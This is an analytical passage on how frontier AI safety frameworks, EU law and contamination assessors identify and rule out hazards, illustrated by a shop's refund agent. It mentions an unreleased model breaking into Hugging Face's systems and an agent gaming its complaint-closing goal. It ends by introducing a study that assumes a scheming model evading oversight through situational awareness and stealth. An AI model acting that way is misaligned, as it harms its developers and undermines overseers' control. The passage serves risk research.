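OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers the European code's four compulsory risks. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. The two lists differ noticeably:

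| Risk | European code | OpenAI's own framework, 2025 | OpenAI's framework for legal duties, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Compulsory | Tracked | Covered, with tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Compulsory | Research | Covered, threat models still in development |
| Cyber | Compulsory | Tracked | Covered, with tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Part of loss of control | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
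| Loss of control | Compulsory | Several parts under research | Covered, most tiers exploratory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Excluded | Covered, no tiers yet |

The 2025 framework may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model was approaching the highest cyber threshold. Much of the document dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

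OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires different safeguards for different tracked categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against a model acting against its developer's wishes. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls.

Google DeepMind organises its framework around "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds. In its September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation and sharpened the definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest governance. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI research that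 a model carries out on its own, and listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

These lists overlap heavily, and the teams that wrote them read one another's work. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one influence on its selection criteria, and notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. Agreement among the lists is therefore weaker evidence of good coverage than it would be if the teams had searched separately. If one influential framework omits a hazard, the others may well omit it too.

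### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The company has explained only a few of its exclusions, so several of the examples below are hypothetical.

The risk must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. This excludes vague worries, such as the idea that millions of AI agents trading with one another could somehow disrupt the world's food supply. That may be possible, but it doesn't meet the criterion until someone describes the steps. The criterion also excludes real pathways that nobody has thought of.

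For a hazard to count as measurable, OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities to its research list in 2025, explaining that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting and citing physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The secrecy suggests that OpenAI would struggle to test for the risk, but only the physical barriers suggest that an attack is less likely.

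To count as *severe*, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI dropped persuasion because the risks in that category did not fit its definition of severe harm. The threshold also excludes harms that are large by ordinary standards. If AI-written scams cost a million people £500 each, the total would be £500 million, hundreds of times below the threshold.

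The outcome must be *net new*, meaning that people could not already achieve it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, at the same scale and cost and with the same attackers. If a skilled team of government hackers could already shut down a power grid, it would not count if a model helped them do it again for the same money, but it would count if the model let an amateur do it. A fixed date is useful because, if the comparison moved forward every year, each company could point to its competitors' models and conclude that its own added nothing.

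*Instantaneous or irremediable.* People must feel the harm immediately, or it must have no feasible remedy. Suppose many banks rely on the same model, and for twenty years it wrongly refuses loans to people from poorer districts. The total loss could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But the loss builds up slowly, and regulators could stop the practice and order compensation, so the risk doesn't meet this criterion, whether or not they would act in time.

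A risk must meet all five criteria to pass, so one wrong judgment can exclude it. If an assessor judged each criterion correctly nine times out of ten, and the mistakes were independent, the assessor would wrongly exclude about four in ten of the risks that meet all five (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). The accuracy figure is invented, and real mistakes would probably be related. Assessors of polluted land deliberately err in the other direction, keeping a chemical in the assessment when information is missing. The research categories partly make up for wrongful exclusions, since a risk can fail a criterion and still get attention.

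OpenAI also seems to apply the criteria somewhat flexibly. It tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". If the consequences are hard to predict, nobody has traced the whole pathway to thousands of deaths. Tracking self-improvement still seems right, because waiting until someone has traced it could take too long. If OpenAI had applied the criteria as flexibly to persuasion, it might have kept persuasion on the list.

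### Orphan risks

Persuasion is unusual among risks because dated documents record both when it was removed from the list and when it was added back. Andrew Maynard traces this history in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026), a preprint that compares documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, and was rated on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it sixteen months later, saying that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that it would continue to ban political manipulation and investigate influence operations. In May 2026, OpenAI brought back much of the category as "harmful manipulation" in the document it wrote for regulators.

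Maynard sees little evidence that the danger suddenly grew in between. In his account, the change was that regulators had begun to influence the list. He calls a risk an *orphan* when it matters to society but the organisations in a position to manage it have no settled place for it. After April 2025 OpenAI still worked on persuasion, but it had no published thresholds, no responses committed to in advance, and no public record of how its thinking changed, so it could have reduced the work without anyone outside knowing.

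Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in companies' own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI publishes the first two as criteria. Auditability is whether someone can check how a company handles the risk, and competitive cost is how much managing the risk would disadvantage the company against its rivals. Competitive cost is the hardest to establish from documents, because a company that dropped a risk for commercial reasons would be unlikely to write that down. OpenAI's published explanation for dropping persuasion is consistent with both a commercial motive and a sincere belief that pre-release tests are the wrong tool for the problem.

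He also proposes a measure, the *safety differential*, which is the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. For OpenAI in 2026, the clearest example is manipulation. The comparison needs only public documents and a few days' work, but it can't reveal a risk that both lists omit. Neither list includes the refund agent's tendency to give out addresses, so the differential for that hazard is zero.

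Maynard first drafted the paper with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he examines. He then spent three days rewriting it without the model so that it matched his own views. His account of OpenAI's three documents still holds up, and anyone can check it by comparing them.

Manipulation is back on OpenAI's list, but in the 2026 document OpenAI treats it differently from the other three compulsory risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests before it. The European code requires signatories to estimate probability and severity for every identified risk. They must also define measurable tiers for each risk, though they may use other criteria instead for risks outside the compulsory four. The public document has no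 such tiers for manipulation, so on its face it falls well short of what the code requires. It is a summary, however, and the version for the AI Office may contain more.

### Should the list be short?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the 2025 changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. There is a good case for this focus, because every tracked category needs a threat model, tests, thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI also repeats much of the testing for each deployment the framework covers, and it now releases models more often than ever. Its biological tests alone cover five stages of making a weapon. If the company had to do all this work for fifty categories, it would probably handle most of them badly.

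With a short list, a company can also make stronger promises. OpenAI commits to halting development if a model reaches a "Critical" threshold before the company has specified adequate safeguards. A company can't easily make such a commitment about a risk nobody can measure, because it wouldn't know when to stop. It can handle smaller harms through other policies, as OpenAI says it does.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and warned that the framework's own list of changes was incomplete. Without a complete list, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something about a risk or has stopped making commitments about it.

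The severity threshold also affects which hazards make the list. OpenAI's document for regulators includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 300 people would meet that threshold but not the one in the company's own framework. Neither definition handles accumulated harm well. A thousand incidents that each killed five people would cause 5,000 deaths, but a rule about single incidents would miss all of them.

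The law can also give developers a reason to keep the list short. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), so each commitment it adds is another it could be fined for breaking. The same law limits how far large developers can shorten the list, because it requires them to publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk. But a cautious lawyer would advise against adding less severe hazards that the law doesn't require.

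Companies could resolve much of this dispute by keeping two lists: a short one for expensive tests and binding thresholds, and a longer one of every hazard they considered, with a reason for each exclusion. The longer list would take comparatively little work. OpenAI did part of this in 2025 when it published short explanations of its decisions on persuasion and nuclear capabilities, which made it possible for others to dispute those decisions.

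### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With each score, they gave quotations, their reasoning, and suggestions for improvement.

The totals were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion.

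| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could roughly triple the median identification score by copying its competitors. It would still score less than half the maximum, so no company had a strong commitment to copy on much of what the researchers looked for.

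Within risk identification, companies scored lowest on searching for unknown risks, with most close to zero. Their frameworks focused on categories they had already chosen, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and did not define a process for detecting new threats. One such process is open-ended *red teaming*, in which people probe a model for dangerous behaviour without limiting themselves to a fixed list.

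The scores measure what companies had put in writing. A company may do careful exploratory work that its framework doesn't mention, or fail to follow an excellent process that it describes. It may also have made the commitment elsewhere. For instance, OpenAI and most of its major rivals have signed the European code, which requires open-ended testing. The scoring also involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues took their scoring criteria from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of their co-authors. Someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for AI could reasonably choose different criteria and weights.

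Those objections weaken the precise rankings more than the finding that most companies have almost nothing on unknown risks, which doesn't depend on whether a criterion deserves a weight of two or three. The finding also fits the frameworks' contents, since a company that defines its work through a few chosen categories has little reason to describe how it looks for risks outside them. The scores describe the frameworks of 2025, and the companies have since revised several of them.

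### Legal classes as a screen

Legislators have to decide which AI systems deserve scrutiny before they know what hazards each system has. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this mainly by sorting systems into classes. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. It imposes extensive duties on *high-risk* systems and lighter transparency duties on others, such as chatbots, whose makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining systems have few duties under the Act. General-purpose models have separate rules, which the European code helps developers follow.

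A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use that appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight fields:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

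Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a system first works out its risk class, rather than listing its hazards and then screening them. If the system is high-risk, the maker must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act's duty to identify these risks applies only to high-risk systems.

If the shop moved to Dublin, its refund agent would probably still not be high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III does not list answering customers about household goods. Data protection law would cover the woman's address, but the AI Act would not require anyone to look for harm pathways like hers.

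Article 6(3) adds a way out for systems whose use does appear in Annex III. Such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
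- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating a file.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. A maker that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and give it to the authorities on request. If the authorities disagree, they can require the maker to treat the system as high-risk.

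Here the law rules out a hazard on the grounds that the system does not influence the decision. The maker judges this first, and saves money if it finds no influence. Even an honest maker can get it wrong. The law classifies a system largely by what its maker intends it to do, even though the harm depends on how people use it.

Suppose the Dublin shop buys a tool that turns job applications into a table, with columns for name, qualifications and years of experience. Annex III lists recruitment, but the tool does not rank or score anyone, so its maker classes it as performing a narrow procedural task. When the tool does not recognise a foreign degree, it leaves the cell blank. An employee with 300 applications sorts the table by qualification and reads the first twenty rows.

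The tool has now influenced the decision through a step its maker never saw. The applicants with foreign degrees receive an ordinary rejection, and the written assessment stays in the maker's files until an authority has a reason to ask for it.

The EU AI Act screens general-purpose models by training compute rather than by use, which raises the same problem. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The chairs of the European Commission's code assumed when drafting it that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked for a quick way for developers to contest the presumption for models it covers unnecessarily. The threshold could also miss a model that has the same dangerous capabilities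 but was trained with less compute. The Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it, since the developer would have little reason to volunteer.

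## When a missing link in the causal chain rules a hazard out

The AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks lets a company stop assessing a system early because one condition for harm, influence over a decision, seems to be missing. People who assess polluted land reason the same way and have written down their rules. Those rules are a good place to start because a laboratory can measure what is in the soil, which makes it easier to see where the reasoning works and fails.

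### Source, route and receptor

Under *LCRM* (2025), the UK government's guidance on land contamination, an assessor looks for a source, a pathway and a receptor. The *source* is a contaminant that could cause harm. The *receptor* is whatever it could harm, such as a person, a river or a crop. The *pathway* is a route by which the contaminant could reach the receptor. "Route" is a clearer word for it here, because a "harm pathway" is the whole chain. *LCRM* calls the whole chain a contaminant linkage and states, "Without a linkage, there is not a risk – even if a contaminant is present."

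Keeping people out of a contaminated site removes only the exposure routes that require someone to walk in. Wind can still carry dust over a fence, and solvents can seep into the groundwater beneath the site. The UK Health Security Agency's *Contaminated land in residential settings* (2024) therefore goes too far when it gives the example of a heavily contaminated site that the public cannot enter and concludes that it cannot pose a risk.

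American health assessors split the chain into five elements, as *Exposure Pathway Categories*, from the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), explains: a source, something that carries the contaminant (such as groundwater), a place where people meet it, a way into the body, and people who could be exposed. For each element, the assessor answers yes, no or unknown to whether it is present. A single "no" eliminates the pathway. If there is no "no" but at least one "unknown", the pathway normally counts as "potential" and stays in the assessment. Five yeses make it "completed", but that doesn't mean anyone will fall ill, because illness depends on the dose and the chemical.

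In ATSDR's example, three households got their drinking water from private wells between the 1950s and 2020, when they switched to the public water supply. A solvent depot opened nearby in 1983 and soon had several large spills. The residents first tested their wells in 2015 and found trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent.

| Period | What is missing or unknown | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1983 | There is no solvent | Eliminated |
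| 1983–2015 | Nobody knows when the solvent reached the wells | Potential |
| 2015–2020 | Nothing | Completed |
| From 2020 | Nobody drinks from the wells | Eliminated |

For 32 years the correct answer was "unknown". An assessor who wrote "no" in 2000 because nobody had ever found solvent in the wells would have closed the case while three households may have been drinking it. The elimination in 2020 applies only to drinking water. Solvent vapour that rises into the houses would need its own assessment.

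### A playground in Plant City

The National Oil Company recycled petroleum products on half an acre in Plant City, Florida, until 1980, and collected its spills in an unlined pit. Consultants for the US Environmental Protection Agency took samples there in 1990. The Florida Department of Health's *Health Consultation National Oil Company* (2017) used those samples to sort the site's pathways into ATSDR's categories:

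- *Completed:* workers, trespassers and children at a playground accidentally swallow small amounts of surface soil.
- *Potential:* future residents swallow the soil, or drink from wells that someone drills on the site.
- *Eliminated:* people come into contact with soil more than six inches down, or use water from the municipal wells.

The department seems right to have ruled out the municipal water, since routine tests show it is safe and there were no private wells found within a mile. Its case for ruling out the deeper soil is less convincing. It reasoned that nobody was digging on or near the site in 2017, but it also considered the possibility that people might one day live there. Building houses usually means digging foundations, which would probably restore the missing link.

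The playground shows the risk of relying on old data. Department staff noticed it during a visit in May 2016, and people who worked nearby said that children used it two or three times a week. The consultants in 1990 had taken only five surface soil samples from the whole site, none from the playground. In September 2016 a geologist took four more from the playground's corners, and a laboratory tested them for lead. The lead results were reassuring, but nobody had tested the playground for the site's other contaminants, so the department recommended that the owner do so.

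The department also concluded that the soil was unlikely to harm workers, but that lead elsewhere on the site could harm children living there. An assessor who had considered only workers could have ruled out the lead as a hazard.

### Pathways to harm for modified organisms

Regulators of genetically modified organisms use the same idea with longer chains. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* (Devos, Craig and colleagues, 2019) describes a "pathway to harm" as a chain of events that must all happen to cause the harm. For each step, assessors form the hypothesis that it will not happen, then pick the step that is easiest to test or whose test would be most conclusive. If they can show with enough confidence that this step is highly unlikely, they treat the risk from that pathway as negligible and don't analyse the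 other steps.

One of their examples is a crop that makes a form of RNA designed to switch off a gene in a pest. For the crop to hurt a harmless insect:

1. The plant must make the RNA.
2. The insect must eat it.
3. The RNA must survive the insect's gut.
4. Enough of it must enter the insect's cells to set off their gene-silencing machinery.
5. That machinery must silence one of the insect's own genes.
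6. The loss must injure the insect.

If any step is impossible, harm cannot occur through this pathway. But Devos and colleagues add that when farmers spray the RNA, insects may also absorb it by contact. Harm then no longer requires step 2, even though neither the RNA nor the insect has changed.

A real assessment shows how regulators apply this method. In February 2024 Australia licensed a banana with an added gene that protects it against a soil fungus. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan for DIR 199* (2024) drops scenarios that could not plausibly occur or would not lead to harm. Four concerns went no further than the screen:

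| Concern | Why the regulator dropped it | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gene spreads to other bananas through pollen or seed | The plant is almost sterile | A link is very unlikely |
| The plant loses its resistance to the fungus | The result would be much like an ordinary banana | No worse than now |
| The added genes pass to unrelated organisms | This is rare, and the genes already exist in nature | Very unlikely, and no worse than now |
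| Someone uses the plants without authorisation | The law provides penalties, and the regulator vets applicants | A control makes it less likely |

None of the four reasons is that a link in the chain is missing. The parent variety seldom sets seed and makes little viable pollen, though one study put the viability of pollen from this type of banana at "less than 10%", which could be well above zero. A fertile wild banana that could receive the gene also grows in northern Queensland. Ruling out the hazard therefore depends almost entirely on the plant being nearly sterile. That conclusion may well be right, since the variety has a long record of hardly ever breeding. The penalties are a weaker reason, because they deter only people who think they may be caught.

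The regulator looked more closely at whether the plant could cause poisoning or allergy and whether it could spread as a weed, and found neither to be a substantive risk. The licence still requires its holder to report unintended effects and provides for a review after release.

### One complete pathway is enough

The logic behind all these cases is short. A pathway is complete only if every one of its links is present, but harm needs only one complete pathway:

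harm = (all links of pathway 1) or (all links of pathway 2) or … or (all links of pathway *n*)

To rule out a hazard, an assessor must therefore find at least one missing link in every pathway. A single missing link is enough only if every pathway depends on it. In the fault tree for the address leak, restricting the search broke only one of the two pathways, but an identity check that the man could not pass would break both.

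This makes it harder to rule a hazard out than to identify one. One complete pathway is enough to show that the refund agent could hurt a customer, but showing that it could not requires a claim about every pathway, including those nobody has described.

Many pathways can lead to the same kind of harm. *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* (Connolly, Mumford and colleagues, 2021) examines a proposed release of mosquitoes carrying a *gene drive*, a genetic element that spreads itself through a population. The release is meant to reduce the number of mosquitoes that transmit malaria. The paper starts with 8 potential harms and identifies 46 pathways, 13 of which lead to more disease in people. Finding one missing link would usually rule out only one of those 13 pathways.

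Poisoning from polluted soil is easier to rule out this way than harm from a language model. A contaminant can travel in many ways, but to poison someone it must enter through the mouth, skin or lungs. An assessor who can block all three routes can rule out poisoning, even without a complete list of the ways the contaminant travels. Other hazards remain, such as explosions of gas from old landfill. There is no comparably short list of the ways a language model can affect people. It can give advice, reveal a secret, spend money or persuade, and each new tool adds more.

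### Four premises

A sound rule-out rests on four premises:

1. The link is necessary for the harm.
2. The link is absent.
3. The assessor has considered every pathway to the harm.
4. All this stays true for the whole period and every setting in which people use the system.

The refund agent can violate any of them.

A missing link rules a hazard out only if that link is *necessary* for the harm. Suppose an assessor decides that nobody can cheat a shop out of £2,000 because an employee must approve any refund above £100. A fraudster can still make twenty false claims for £100 each, on twenty orders, and no employee sees any of them. The control works as the shop intended, but the shop still loses £2,000. An inability argument, such as the one Google DeepMind has made about its own models, depends heavily on this premise, because it has to show that harm requires the capability the model lacks.

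An assessor can wrongly conclude that a link is absent. Suppose the database sends the full record with every search, but the employee's screen shows only the goods and the delivery date until the employee clicks to see the address. The assessor watches an employee look up an order and concludes that a search does not return addresses. The assessor observed the screen accurately, but the agent doesn't use the screen, so it receives the address with every search. Evidence about a model's own abilities usually comes from tests, which can similarly miss an ability if nobody asks the model the right question.

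An assessor can rule out a hazard only after considering every pathway to it, because a missing link may block just one. If a shop sends refunds only to the card that paid, she can rule out a thief redirecting a refund to his own bank account. She cannot conclude that thieves are unable to take money from the shop, because one could buy a heater with his own card, falsely claim that it never arrived, and keep both the heater and the refund.

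This overlaps with the question of whether the link is necessary. The twenty small claims are either a way around a link in the old pathway or a new pathway, depending on how the assessor draws the diagram. It still helps to ask both questions, because she rechecks a pathway she has already drawn when she asks "Could this happen without that link?" and looks for other pathways when she asks "How else could the shop lose money?"

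A causal link that is missing when a hazard is ruled out may be present later, or in another deployment. In spring the shop moves to a payment company that can also send refunds to bank accounts, because customers kept complaining about expired cards. The thief's old request is now possible, but nobody thinks to check the agent's hazard list because the agent itself hasn't changed. A second shop that bought the same agent may have had such a payment system from the beginning. If it copied the first shop's assessment, its rule-out was false from the day it opened.

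*LCRM*, guidance for polluted land, warns that a new linkage can arise when contaminants move or land use changes, and that heavier rain in a changing climate can create new routes. At the next stage, assessors may go back to linkages they ruled out earlier. ATSDR asks assessors to consider the past, present and future before they eliminate anything, and to explain their reasons in writing. A note that reads "not possible while refunds go only to the original card" might prompt whoever changes the payment system to reconsider the hazard.

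All four premises are also harder to defend for AI than for land, because people look for another route when one is blocked, and a capable AI agent may too, unlike a solvent whose path into a well has been sealed. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that AI systems can generate failure paths that are missing from the assessors' diagrams, and compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. For example, an agent with the goal of closing as many customer complaints as possible might discover that paying doubtful claims closes them fastest.

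### Putting numbers on the chain

Few links are completely absent, so assessors often end up with a small probability. As in an event tree, they multiply the conditional probabilities of the links:

P(pathway) = P(link 1) × P(link 2, given link 1) × P(link 3, given links 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the shop has told its agent never to give out addresses, and someone estimates the following for the coming year. A stranger asks about another person's parcel (0.9). The search finds the record (0.9). Nothing checks who is asking (0.9). The reply contains the address anyway (0.01). These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

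0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0073

The first three links are close to certain, so nearly all the protection comes from the last one. This is why assessors look for a weak link and concentrate on it.

Now suppose the pathways that nobody has listed have a combined probability of 0.02. The probability that a stranger learns an address by any pathway is then at most the sum:

0.0073 + 0.02 ≈ 0.027

It is "at most" because a listed and an unlisted pathway could both happen in the same year, and the sum would count that year twice. Next, the shop improves its instructions until the weak link is ten times weaker, at 0.001:

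0.0007 + 0.02 ≈ 0.021

The listed pathway has become ten times safer, but the total risk has fallen by only about a quarter. More work on that link cannot bring the total below 0.02. If the shop had left the link alone and instead found and eliminated half of the unlisted risk, the total would have been about 0.017.

If the shop had promised to keep the risk below one in a thousand, its paperwork would show a risk of 0.0007, which is within the limit. The actual risk would be about twenty times the limit, and nobody at the shop would know, because the list doesn't include the 0.02.

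The weak link's own number deserves suspicion as well. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the assessor has misunderstood how the agent works, and that in that case it gives out the address half the time. The link's probability is then no longer 0.01:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

The pathway's probability rises almost sixfold, from 0.0073 to about 0.043. Most of the risk now comes from the possibility that the assessor is wrong. This is typical when a hazard is ruled out, because an estimate of one in a hundred is rarely more reliable than the understanding behind it. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an entire assessment may be invalid if its assumptions fail, and complain that assessors of AI often don't write their assumptions down.

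### Barriers that fail together

An assessor can also set a hazard aside because several barriers stand in its way. Say the shop has three. It instructs the agent not to reveal addresses, it runs a filter that deletes addresses from outgoing e-mail, and a second model reads each reply before the mail tool sends it. When a stranger asks for an address, each barrier fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with this probability:

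0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

One in a thousand looks good for three mediocre barriers. But suppose that all three recognise an address mainly by its postcode. Some customers live in places like "the white cottage behind the church", and the delivery driver manages without a postcode. If this sort of address turns up in 5 per cent of requests and gets past all three barriers, the probability is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

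That is about fifty times higher than the first answer. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, because one cause defeats several barriers at once. Adding another barrier, the usual remedy, does almost nothing. A fourth barrier that also fails one time in ten and has the same blind spot lowers the total only to 0.0501. Improving one of the existing barriers so that it detects half of the unusual addresses would lower it to about 0.028.

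The shop could easily miss this shared weakness if it tests each barrier separately with ordinary addresses, finds that each fails about one time in ten, and multiplies the results. Only a test of all three together, with addresses like the white cottage, would reveal it. To avoid this mistake, chemical engineers who count layers of protection give credit only to layers that are independent of one another. AI safeguards may not be independent, because a company often builds them from the same model or trains them on similar examples.

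Pathways can share a cause too. Connolly and colleagues found that how well the gene drive reduced mosquito numbers would directly affect 35 of their 46 pathways. For many of them, fewer mosquitoes would mean less exposure, so if the drive worked less well than planned, these supposedly separate risks would increase together. For a few, the risk comes from the drive succeeding. If the mosquitoes disappear, for instance, a competing species could take their place and crowd out something valuable. An assessor who relied on the drive's success to set aside the first group would have to take the second more seriously.

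### Absent, unlikely and no worse than before

The banana assessment mixed several grounds for dropping a concern, and the label "ruled out" tends to hide which one an assessor used. They permit different things:

| Ground | Example from the shop | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The link is absent | The payment system cannot send money to a thief's bank account | Stop analysing this pathway until the payment system changes |
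| The link is unlikely | The agent seldom gives out addresses, because the shop told it not to | Spend less effort on it, but keep the controls and count the failures |
| No worse than existing tools | The agent gives wrong advice about heaters as often as the employees do | Choose the agent over the employees for this task, if nothing else differs |
| Nobody knows | The model may or may not give dangerous advice about cleaning products | Nothing yet, so the hazard goes on to full analysis |

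The last row follows a recommendation about insects with gene drives, made by advisers to the European Food Safety Authority in *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation* (2020). If assessors cannot establish whether a pathway is valid or what its consequences would be, they can examine existing knowledge more closely or carry the pathway forward into the analysis.

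The difference between an absent link and an unlikely one matters most when there are many attempts. If the payment system cannot pay a stranger, a million requests produce no payments. But if the agent gives out an address once in a hundred times, someone who sends a hundred different messages, which can be written in an afternoon, has about a 63 per cent chance of getting it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), assuming the attempts are independent. A capable agent that keeps retrying a task produces the same effect, even when the user means no harm.

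In practice the two often merge. ATSDR counts an element as eliminated if it is "extremely unlikely" ever to be present, and Devos and colleagues accept a step that is highly unlikely. This is reasonable where assessors can put an upper limit on the number of opportunities for the event to occur, but the wording gets firmer as others repeat it. The Australian regulator's summary says the modified banana has "very limited ability" to pass on its new genes. The Australian Banana Growers' Council's *FAQ* tells the public that banana plants are effectively sterile and that genes "cannot be transferred" from one to another. The difference is trivial for a shopper, but an assessor who started from the growers' version would see no reason to monitor anything.

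The same mistake can happen when a safeguard is supposed to remove a link from the causal chain. *New developments in biotechnology applied to animals* (2025), a review of European guidance, describes animals that scientists have modified to be sterile. If the modification works only some of the time, some of the animals released will be fertile. Ruling out the hazard therefore requires evidence that the animals are sterile, not just that scientists designed them to be.

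An assessor who cannot show that harm won't happen may still be able to show that the risk is tolerable. *The Integration of Science and Policy in Regulatory Decision-Making*, which concerns genetically modified crops, separates the hypothesis of "no harm" from that of "no unacceptable risk". Evidence for "no harm" also supports "no unacceptable risk". Evidence against "no harm" doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable, because people may accept some risk in return for a benefit. But they should know they are accepting it, and they won't if the assessor has labelled the hazard as ruled out.

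"No worse than before" is a claim about *marginal risk*, the risk that a new system adds to what people already face. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "net new" is also about marginal risk. The requirement makes sense because if a model only repeats what any library book explains, withholding it protects nobody and wastes effort that the company could use on real dangers. Devos and colleagues likewise ask whether a new product would cause new harms or only cause existing ones in a different way.

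The answer depends on what the new technology is compared with. Connolly and colleagues quote a proposed safety standard under which gene-drive mosquitoes should do no more harm to human health than unmodified mosquitoes, and no more harm to the ecosystem than other conventional ways of controlling mosquitoes. The second comparison allows much more harm if the conventional way is to spray insecticide that also kills other insects.

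Volume matters as well. Suppose the shop's employees answer 40,000 messages a year and wrongly disclose an address once in 10,000 replies, which makes four disclosures a year. The agent has the same error rate per reply, but it answers all 100,000 messages that arrive, so it makes ten disclosures a year.

The baseline can also drift. If each version of a model is 10 per cent riskier than the last, a reviewer may call every one "about the same as the previous version", but after ten such increases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰).

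Finally, the average risk can be low even when the risk to one person is high. The shop might argue that its agent adds almost nothing to the risk, because a man who wants an address can usually find it on a people-search website for £20. That could be true for most customers, but the woman who moved to get away from her former partner has probably kept her new address off such websites. The shop may be the only place where he can get it.

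## Is the missing link really necessary? Google DeepMind's inability argument and its review

Google DeepMind has relied on a missing link to set aside a far larger hazard than a leaked address, the risk that one of its own models might secretly work against the company. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues made this argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025). They supposed that the model was *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued aims its developers never intended, and argued that it would still lack the skills to cause severe harm. This avoided the much harder problem of proving that the model had good intentions. A safety case that rests on a missing capability is called an *inability argument*.

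A model is *scheming* if it pursues misaligned aims covertly and strategically. To do this, it would seem to need both *situational awareness* and *stealth*. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment, such as what it can access and who checks its work. Stealth is the ability to get around that checking.

### The argument, premise by premise

Phuong and colleagues drew their claims as a diagram, which Barrett and colleagues (2026) took apart in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In plain words, it runs like this:

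1. *Awareness is necessary.* A misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues cite expert consensus.
2. *Stealth is necessary.* It also needs as much stealth as the most skilled humans have. Companies already oversee their employees, and this has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging them. An AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.
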